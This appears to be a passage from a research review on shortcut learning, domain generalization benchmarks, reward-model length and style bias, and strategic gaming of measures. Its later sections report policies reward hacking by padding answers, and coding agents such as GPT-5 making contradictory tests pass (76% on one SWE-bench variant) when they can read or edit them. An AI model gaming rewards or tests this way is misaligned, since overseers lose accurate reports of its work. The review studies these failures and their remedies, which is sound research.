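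Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a nonlinear network can have an IRM penalty close to zero and match the best core-only classifier on almost all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained classifier on other inputs. In an environment moderately far from the training ones, this network uses the shortcuts for nearly every input, and it is wrong more than 97% of the time if their link to the label has reversed strongly enough. A low IRM penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will avoid shortcuts in the environments where IRM is supposed to help, although the proof doesn't show that training will find such a network.

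### Adding a bottleneck

IRM can fail for a different reason when the core feature determines the label completely. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a core feature that equals the label and a shortcut that usually does, both 0 or 1. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 when

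2 · core + 1 · shortcut ≥ 1.5

This classifier is right on every training example, because the core feature outweighs the shortcut. The same is true of infinitely many other classifiers that put some weight on the shortcut. IRM can't distinguish between them, because each is already optimal in every environment, and adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help. The classifier makes errors only when the shortcut takes a new value. If the shortcut rises to 2, for instance because a color is stronger than any in the training data, the classifier predicts 1 even when the core feature is 0.

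An information bottleneck can break the tie, because it favors dropping a shortcut that adds nothing to the core feature. When the core feature doesn't determine the label, the bottleneck can favor the shortcut, as in the earlier 95%/80% example, and IRM's requirement becomes useful again. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two by minimizing

Σₑ [ loss + λ · IRM penalty + γ · variance of the output ]

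The variance stands in for the amount of information. The table shows which methods provably work in two of the cases they analyzed.

| Case | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, core features hold all the information about the label | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regression, shortcuts add information about the label | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both guarantees are for linear models and need strong conditions. In the classification case, the core features must stay within the range covered by the training data, but the shortcuts need not. If the core features can also go outside that range, and a clear gap separates the classes in training, several boundaries fit the data equally well and no algorithm is guaranteed to pick the right one. If both kinds of feature stay within the combinations already present in training, ERM and IRM work without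 a bottleneck. The regression case requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions.

Only the combined method in the table works in both cases, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when engineers don't know which case they have. But it was less dependable in practice. On a synthetic classification task with three environments, the error was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and 0% for both bottleneck methods. With six environments, ERM with a bottleneck had an error of 2%, but the combined method's error rose to 43%.

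Results on photographs are weaker still. ERM with a bottleneck originally scored 56.4% on Terra Incognita, a set of pictures of wild animals from cameras at different sites. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated the test, ERM with a bottleneck scored 50.3%, compared with 49.0% for ERM alone. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the bottleneck version scored 65.6%, below ERM's 67.1%.

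### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization and tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and gave every method the same number of tuning attempts. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. They released the test suite as DomainBed.

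ERM averaged 67.0%, compared with 66.4% for domain-adversarial training, 66.1% for the version that aligns each label separately and 66.0% for IRM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on several datasets, probably because the researchers used a larger network, tuned it carefully and randomly altered the training images.

These random alterations discard information too. Changing or removing a training image's colors makes color a less reliable cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this a form of feature removal, and expect it to help when the alterations happen to cancel a shortcut. ERM's success is therefore evidence that simple alterations, which people chose in advance, worked about as well as methods that try to learn from the environments what to discard. It is not evidence against discarding information in general.

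Tuning was a particular problem for IRM. On colored digits, where the link between color and label differed across environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments. When they chose settings using data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Models that use the shortcut score well on validation data from the training environments, so engineers who tune on that data can end up rejecting the settings that would remove the shortcut. But engineers facing a new environment have no data from it to tune on.

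### Larger models

Newer comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed, although specialized methods do better in some of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results for the same type of network on four of the DomainBed datasets. The table compares them with the 2020 results, averaged over the same four datasets. The CORAL method matches the averages and correlations of features across environments.

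| Method | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| IRM | 58.7% | 52.2% |

The specialized methods probably scored lower in 2026 because of differences in tuning, so the newer figures may understate their performance. SAGM, the best newer method with the same network, reached 61.9%. ERM also reached 61.9% with a small transformer, a more recent type of network, although the transformer did worse on the animal pictures.

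Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their figures are somewhat more favorable. JAT, a method that uses gradient reversal, beat ERM by between 0.5 and 4.1 points in all ten of the main comparisons with several training environments. In diagnosing motor faults, ERM scored 69.9%, the best method 78.2%, and a network trained on the target environment 99.9%, so the best method left most of the gap between ERM and that network.

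The results for phone sensors were less encouraging. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative training objective was significantly better than ERM at recognizing what a phone's owner was doing, and that several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings.

Large pretrained models improve accuracy more than any of these methods do. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with plain ERM on features from a large version of CLIP scored 98.6% on PACS, compared with 85.7% for ERM in 2020. The paper also tried the opposite of invariance by giving the classifier each picture's style as an input. This usually helped, but the largest models benefited little or not at all.

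Removing information about the environment can even worsen CLIP's performance. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that domain-adversarial training gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's method beat ordinary fine-tuning by training the encoder to retain information about the environment and discarding it only where the network makes its decision.

CLIP may do well on these tests because its training data already included the "new" environments. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers retrained CLIP on natural images only. Its accuracy on other styles fell to about that of models trained on ImageNet alone. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had already pointed out that DomainBed's rules don't account for what a network learned in pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*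 (2024) partly addresses this by scoring methods separately on the pictures that pretraining covered badly.

Some methods still improve on a strong pretrained model. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), ERM averaged 74.3% over five datasets with a large CLIP model, and the paper's method scored 4.7 points higher. That method merges models trained on different environments, so we can learn little from its success about discarding information.

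### Can the benchmarks reveal a benefit?

A test can show the benefit of removing a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the test environment. If the shortcut from hospitals A and B still agrees with the label 90% of the time at a third hospital, a method that correctly removed it will seem to have failed.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks are like this third hospital. Its evidence is that, across many models, those that do better in the training environments also do better in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a shortcut were doing serious harm, the models that relied on it most would tend to do well in training and badly in the new environment, which would break the pattern. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal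 Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), says that a test is useful only if the shortcut's link to the label reverses or becomes much weaker in the new environment.

Most of the audited datasets show accuracy on the line, including many image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Averaging over datasets makes a benefit even harder to detect, because the few tests that could reveal one are combined with many that can't.

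Results on the colored digits depend heavily on the choice of training environments. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), networks trained only on environments where color and label were linked in the same direction did badly on an environment where the link was reversed. Adding one training environment with a reversed link brought accuracy on that environment much closer to accuracy on the others.

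Methods can perform very differently when a test does break the shortcut. The 2026 paper on domain adaptation that found the background and gender aligned reports that its method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA. The method used a small amount of unlabeled data from the target environment, which domain generalization doesn't allow. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also suggests that color or background may be unusually easy to remove compared with the subtler shifts in DomainBed.

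The existing benchmarks are defensible if shortcuts usually keep working in new environments. In that case, ERM's good scores reflect real conditions, and removing shortcuts would usually lower accuracy. Among Yang and colleagues' X-ray models, for example, those that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate at other hospitals. The audit shows that the benchmarks can't measure protection against harmful shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often engineers will need that protection.

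High average accuracy can also hide the cases where they do need it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that did better in training did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some examples by chance, so the size of the groups and the recognizable content their examples share are better evidence than their existence. In a hospital, one such group could be patients with a collapsed lung who have not yet received a chest tube. A model could miss many of these cases and still have high overall accuracy.

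## Can a reward model be made blind to length and style?

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and engineers then train that language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. If answers score well just for being long, the policy learns to write long answers. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The policy can therefore learn to trigger a reward model's shortcuts, whereas nobody chooses a hospital's patients to trigger a classifier's shortcut.

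### From preferences to a score

The training data for a reward model consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. In the usual procedure, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, engineers take an existing language model and add a linear layer that turns its internal representation into a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model converts two rewards into a probability:

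P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, people should prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Length slightly predicts which response is preferred. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from open preference datasets in which the longer response was preferred between 56% and 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore lower its training loss by giving some reward for length.

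Training the policy then magnifies this small preference. Engineers usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, and a setting β fixes the size of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy answers prompt x with response y. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting policy, but the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.5 points. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the longer one 62% of the time, which is within the range found in the data. But if β is 0.1, the best policy is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to give the longer response as the shorter one.

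### What a bottleneck keeps

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in 2025, puts an information bottleneck inside the reward model. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each response into a compressed representation, from which the model computes the reward.
2. Training uses the bottleneck objective, with people's preferences as the labels.
3. While the policy trains, a penalty lowers the reward of any response whose representation is far from those of the starting policy's responses.
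4. A statistical test flags the most distant responses as probable reward hacking.

The penalty and the test both use the Mahalanobis distance D, which allows for how much each number in the representation normally varies and how the numbers vary together:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the starting policy's responses. If those representations are normally distributed, D² has a known distribution, and the test can flag any response whose D² is so large that the chance of a value at least that large is below, for example, 1%. Engineers can use the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop training.

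Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked responses were consistently outliers. Policies trained with InfoRM did better than those trained with a standard reward model, and the distance penalty improved them further. GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and identified the reward-hacked responses, so neither result can show whether GPT-4 itself overrates long answers.

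The test also checks each response separately, so it can miss a moderate shift in all of them. If the representation were a single number, a policy that shifted every response by one standard deviation would raise the flagged share only from 1% to about 6%.

A more basic objection is that a bottleneck tends to preserve whatever predicts the label, and length helps predict the recorded preferences, even though Miao and colleagues give length bias as an example of what reward models wrongly learn. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, knowing which one is longer provides about 0.03 bits about the label. A bottleneck strong enough to drop such a weak feature would also drop any sign of quality that predicted people's choices equally weakly.

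ODIN, another method from 2024, instead targets a specific shortcut, length. It trains a reward model with two output layers, or heads, one for length and one for content quality. Engineers discard the length head before training the policy. Like InfoRM, ODIN requires training a new reward model, while several methods from 2026 edit one that is already trained.

### Projecting out a length direction

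In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested such an edit on five reward models. Four were recent and among the best available for their size, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

They first had a language model solve grade-school math problems many times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), and had the same language model rewrite the correct one at greater length (477 words). They then edited each reward model in three steps:

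1. Record the final-layer representation h of each verbose correct solution and each concise correct solution.
2. Subtract the concise average from the verbose average and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. For every new response, replace h with h − α · (p·h) · p before computing the reward. Setting α to 1 removes everything along p.

This is a single round of null-space projection, applied just before a linear last layer, where linear erasure works best.

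A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was concise or verbose. The table shows how often each model picked the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise, original | Concise, edited | Verbose, original | Verbose, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
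| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's scores depended almost entirely on length, and it did no better than chance once the edit had removed the length direction. The four newer models were biased toward shorter answers and often ranked a verbose correct solution below a shorter wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrecting.

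The overcorrection depends on the kind of text, so a model can penalize length in math solutions while its rewards rise with length elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the newer models' rewards still rose with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), perhaps because longer responses are better there. The edit raised these correlations slightly, as it should if it reverses a penalty on verbosity. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3%.

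Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt, a common alternative to training a policy. On math problems, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. For open-ended prompts, they computed a new length direction from open-ended text. The edit improved the choices of four models on these prompts but made AllenAI-Llama-8B's worse, with a length-adjusted win rate of 46.2% against the unedited version.

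### Doubt, position and agreement

The same procedure can find directions for other biases. For uncertainty, the researchers compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When a correct answer began with this hedge, the reward models ranked it above a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The projection removed almost all of this difference.

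Ideally, though, a reward model would score a direct answer higher when it can identify the correct answer and a hedged one higher when it can't. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B always scored the direct version of a correct answer higher on a set of math questions, whether or not it could pick out that answer from the alternatives. After the edit, it scored the direct version higher 59.9% of the time when it could pick out the answer and 50.8% of the time when it couldn't. The edit removed a bias against hedging, but the model's preference for hedged answers was only weakly related to its uncertainty.

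Another test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred label tracked its accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because that model's preferences already contained useful information about accuracy. Removing only half of the confidence component avoided this loss, so engineers need to measure how useful a feature is before deciding how much of it to remove.

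Reward models also scored answers differently depending on their position in a list. In one multiple-choice test, the projection cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. It barely affected two of the Skywork models, so it reduced position bias less consistently than the other two biases.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models scored agreement highest in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer. The researchers computed a direction from responses that agreed and responses that disagreed, and projected it out. On one benchmark, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.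 On math questions, the projection made AllenAI-Llama-8B agree with wrong suggestions more often.

A reward model has to determine both whether a response agrees with the user and whether the user is right. Agreement is therefore like the negation words that Joshi and colleagues studied, which a classifier needs but must combine with their context.

Fein and colleagues also report a previously undescribed bias toward the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 in one case. They class this bias as too complex for a linear fix, but their evidence is mixed. After they removed one direction from the representations, a new linear classifier for style scored between 0.53 and 0.62 AUROC,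 compared with 0.51 to 0.77 for length, which they class as simple.

### Formatting features

RM-Bench, a widely used test of style bias, makes methods easier to compare. It contains each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect one in Normal comparisons, and the less elaborate style in Hard comparisons. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three. A method that removes the bias should therefore lower Easy accuracy as well as raise Hard accuracy. If Hard accuracy then exceeds Easy accuracy, the method has reversed the bias.

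In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited formatting features inside six reward models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features are recognizable, such as one that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They then picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero, and rebuilt the layer's activity from the rest. Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. This narrowed the average gap between Easy and Hard from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, which the method did not target.

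Sun and colleagues compared this with subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain responses from each edited layer. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, where 50% is chance. On one model, Easy accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 20.8% and Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the subtraction had reversed the bias. The researchers conclude that sparse features are necessary.

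The comparison by Sun and colleagues does not rule out the projection that Fein and colleagues used. Subtraction takes the same amount from every response, even those without formatting, while projection removes only as much as each response contains. Subtracting a fixed amount in the final layer would lower every reward equally, so it would not change any ranking. But Sun and colleagues subtracted it in earlier layers, where the nonlinear steps that follow can turn the subtraction into large errors.

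Features found in one reward model could also transfer poorly to another. Applying one model's ten features to another model, Tulu, raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average by 6.5 points.

### Freezing individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, targeted five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap in wording between prompt and response. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity correlated with it most strongly and fixed them at their median values. This is meant to estimate what the rewards would have been if both responses had been alike in these features. The method edited 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model (GRM) and 0.085% in another (FsfairX).

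They compared it with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. The other, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of reward against length over many responses and subtracts the curve's value from each reward. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Method | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
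| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Fitted length curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neurons fixed | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

On this test, Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard, as they say it does, but mostly because it changes very little. For FsfairX, the small changes go in the wrong direction. The fitted curve almost closed the gap for GRM but reversed the bias for FsfairX.

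The method did better in a more practical test. The researchers had each reward model rank five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained a language model to favor the best response over the worst. With GRM's rankings, fixing the neurons raised Llama 3's win rate against a reference model from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty gave a higher length-adjusted win rate (44.5%) but cut the unadjusted one to 40.2%. Another language model judged these comparisons, so some of the differences may come from the judge's biases.

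### Reweighting the preference pairs

Wang and colleagues instead corrected the training data with a method called patterning, which weights each preference pair based on its expected effect on the Easy, Normal and Hard losses on RM-Bench.

To estimate these effects, they trained a reward model and sampled many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies with a low loss on a given pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help on Hard. More precisely:

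effect of pair j on a split = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on pair j − average training loss)

The researchers then solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs.

On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The evaluation is somewhat biased in the method's favor, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

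Wang and colleagues tried a simpler alternative, setting weights of a similar size by length alone, and it did far worse. Hard accuracy was higher than Easy accuracy, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was much larger. Patterning's weights were only weakly related to length, with a correlation of −0.23 between a pair's weight and how many more words the preferred response had.

Even these weights made the reward model worse at preferring a helpful answer to a refusal when a harmless request merely sounds dangerous. Easy accuracy on such requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. Because the preferred answer in these pairs was also the longer one, patterning had reduced their weight or reversed them, which also weakened what the model learned about refusals.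 Restoring their normal weights recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on Hard.

The researchers also set separate targets for chat, code, math and two kinds of safety question. This nearly eliminated the damage to harmless requests, but the gain on Hard shrank to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours of computation on high-end chips. The weights worked about equally well for smaller and larger models in the same family, but much worse for a model from another family.

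### When one bias replaces another

With all these methods, the policy can still exploit any shortcuts that remain. After a correction removes one shortcut, training pushes the policy toward another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

They trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty.

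| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

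It is less clear that optimization moved from one shortcut to another. A policy trained with a length penalty may drop hedges and reasoning because they add words, even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. A penalty also rewards brevity instead of making the reward model ignore length, and this reward model was already penalizing verbose math solutions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against length penalties than against removing length from the representation. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against their edited reward models, so their results don't show whether projection has similar side effects.

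Shinoda and colleagues' experiments contain a smaller sign of substitution. When they used GRM's rankings to train a policy based on Gemma 2, the length penalty shortened its responses but raised the average number of exclamation marks per response from 0.50 to 0.66. With FsfairX, the penalty did not change the number of exclamation marks.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained after the correction with the one trained before it:

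| True quality of responses | Other shortcut features unchanged | Other shortcut features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish success from overcorrection or substitution, even if the scorer knows each response's true quality. The proof compares four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test set but different starting policies. Every score on the test set is therefore the same in all four cases, but the outcomes are success, success with side effects, overcorrection and substitution. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

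A standard check for length bias, the correlation between reward and length across all responses, can miss bias among responses to the same prompt. On a set of open-ended prompts, the fitted length curve cut this correlation from an average of 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 responses compares only responses to the same prompt. Among those, all four newer reward models now favored shorter responses, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On math problems, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

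Ranking tests also don't measure the size of the rewards, which affects any policy trained on them. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no effect on ranking accuracy. In the formula for the best policy, dividing all rewards by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. The policy would then stay closer to its starting point, so a drop in reward hacking might come from weaker optimization rather than removing the bias.

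Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. For twelve, the published results showed that the resulting policy had improved but not what happened to a stated set of other shortcuts. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

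They include sycophancy partly because it is related to length. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described personal conflicts and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a correction that favors short responses could also favor flattery. The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the experiment. A policy that passes all the recommended checks may still have moved toward a shortcut that nobody measured.

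## Does withholding information stop people and AI agents from gaming a measure?

A policy games a measure when it pads its answers to get a higher score from a reward model, and people do the same when they buy fake reviews or cram for an admissions test. Whoever relies on the measure can give it less weight, which reduces the gain from manipulating it. They can also keep an agent from reading what it would exploit, such as the tests that will grade its code. If the agent learns from rewards, engineers can stop later rewards from reinforcing its earlier actions.

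### Using manipulable data less

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a designer who judges people by data that those people can change. A search engine, for example, ranks websites partly by their text, which the owners can adjust. It wants to rank each site by its true relevance, η. Owners also differ in gaming ability, γ, which covers both their skill at manipulating search engines and their willingness to do it. The search engine observes the data x and assigns a ranking score y with a linear rule:

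y = βx + β₀

The weight β sets how strongly the ranking depends on the data, and the owners respond to it:

x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. If β is zero, owners gain nothing from manipulation and x equals η. As β grows, x depends more on gaming ability and becomes a worse guide to relevance. The harm comes from differences in gaming ability that the designer can't observe. If all owners had the same ability, the designer could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every x.

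The designer wants to minimize the average of (y − η)². In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If the designer chooses β₀ as well as possible, the average loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The table splits this loss into two parts. Estimation loss is the error that would remain if the designer made the best linear use of the data. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using a different weight.

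| Designer's approach | Weight β | Estimation loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commit in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimate until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Assume that nobody will manipulate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A designer who studies websites before anyone tries to game the ranking finds that x equals η and chooses a weight of 1. Once the website owners respond, this rule does no better than ignoring the data. If the designer then keeps re-estimating the best weight and the owners keep adjusting, the weight settles at 0.68.

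Misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero when the weight is 0.68, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost nothing to it. The lower weight also reduces manipulation, which lowers estimation loss by more. The designer therefore gains by reducing the weight to 0.59. Below that, the added misallocation loss outweighs the reduction in estimation loss.

This only works if the designer can commit to the lower weight. Once the owners have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data are more reliable, and the best weight for those data is 0.74. Switching to it would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But if the owners expect the switch, they will manipulate more, and the loss will be 0.37. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply here, because the owners change their data in response to how they expect the designer to use them.

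Commitment is harder in a competitive market. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to rivals that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect such a market to settle at the equivalent of 0.68. Getting below that might take government intervention or collusion.

In the model, the best approach is to give manipulable data less weight, but always more than zero. When relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight that re-estimation would reach. Removing length from a reward model amounts to giving length a weight of zero. This is never the best choice in the model, because the model assumes that the data would reliably indicate quality if nobody manipulated them.

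Commitment can matter much more when the worst candidates are the most eager to manipulate, as when sellers of shoddy products buy the most fake reviews. In the most extreme case that Frankel and Kartik consider, re-estimation does barely better than ignoring the data, while commitment is almost perfect.

The result also depends on what the designer wants to know. A college might value the ability to study hard for a test, which is part of gaming ability in the model. If the college values this ability enough, the conclusion can reverse, because putting more weight on test scores can reveal more about who has it.

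### When does a system have reason to respond?

Hiding information from an agent limits what the agent can do rather than how much it gains. Everitt and colleagues provide a way to check in advance whether hiding a variable will have the intended effect. They draw a causal diagram with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its payoff, and others for the rest of the situation. An arrow from a variable into the decision, called an information link, means that the agent observes that variable.

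A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The system doesn't have to observe the variable directly. The test has two steps:

1. For each observation, check whether the diagram allows it to add anything about the payoff, given the decision and the other observations. If it can't, delete its information link.
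2. Look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision in the remaining diagram. A response incentive is possible if there is such a path and impossible if there isn't.

In the earlier grade-prediction example, the inputs are gender and high school. The first step deletes the link from gender, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so a response incentive on race is possible.

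Removing the link from high school breaks that path, and responding to race no longer improves the model's predictions. But high school was also its only useful input, so the best it can now do is predict the same grade for everyone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the test rules out every response incentive that the diagram alone can rule out. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it needs a correct diagram. If one of the remaining inputs is correlated with race, the diagram is missing a path. The test also describes optimal policies, but real networks often use features that an optimal policy would ignore, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

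A related criterion covers what a system has reason to influence. A system can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its payoff. If a coding agent's payoff depends on passing tests that it can both read and edit, it may have reason to respond to the tests and to change them. Hiding the tests removes the information link. Making them read-only breaks the path from the agent's decision to the tests but leaves the information link.

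### Coding agents and their tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured both remedies in *ImpossibleBench*. They took coding tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. They instructed the agent to follow the specification, so an honest agent should fail, and every pass counts as cheating.

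With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single file instead of a large codebase.

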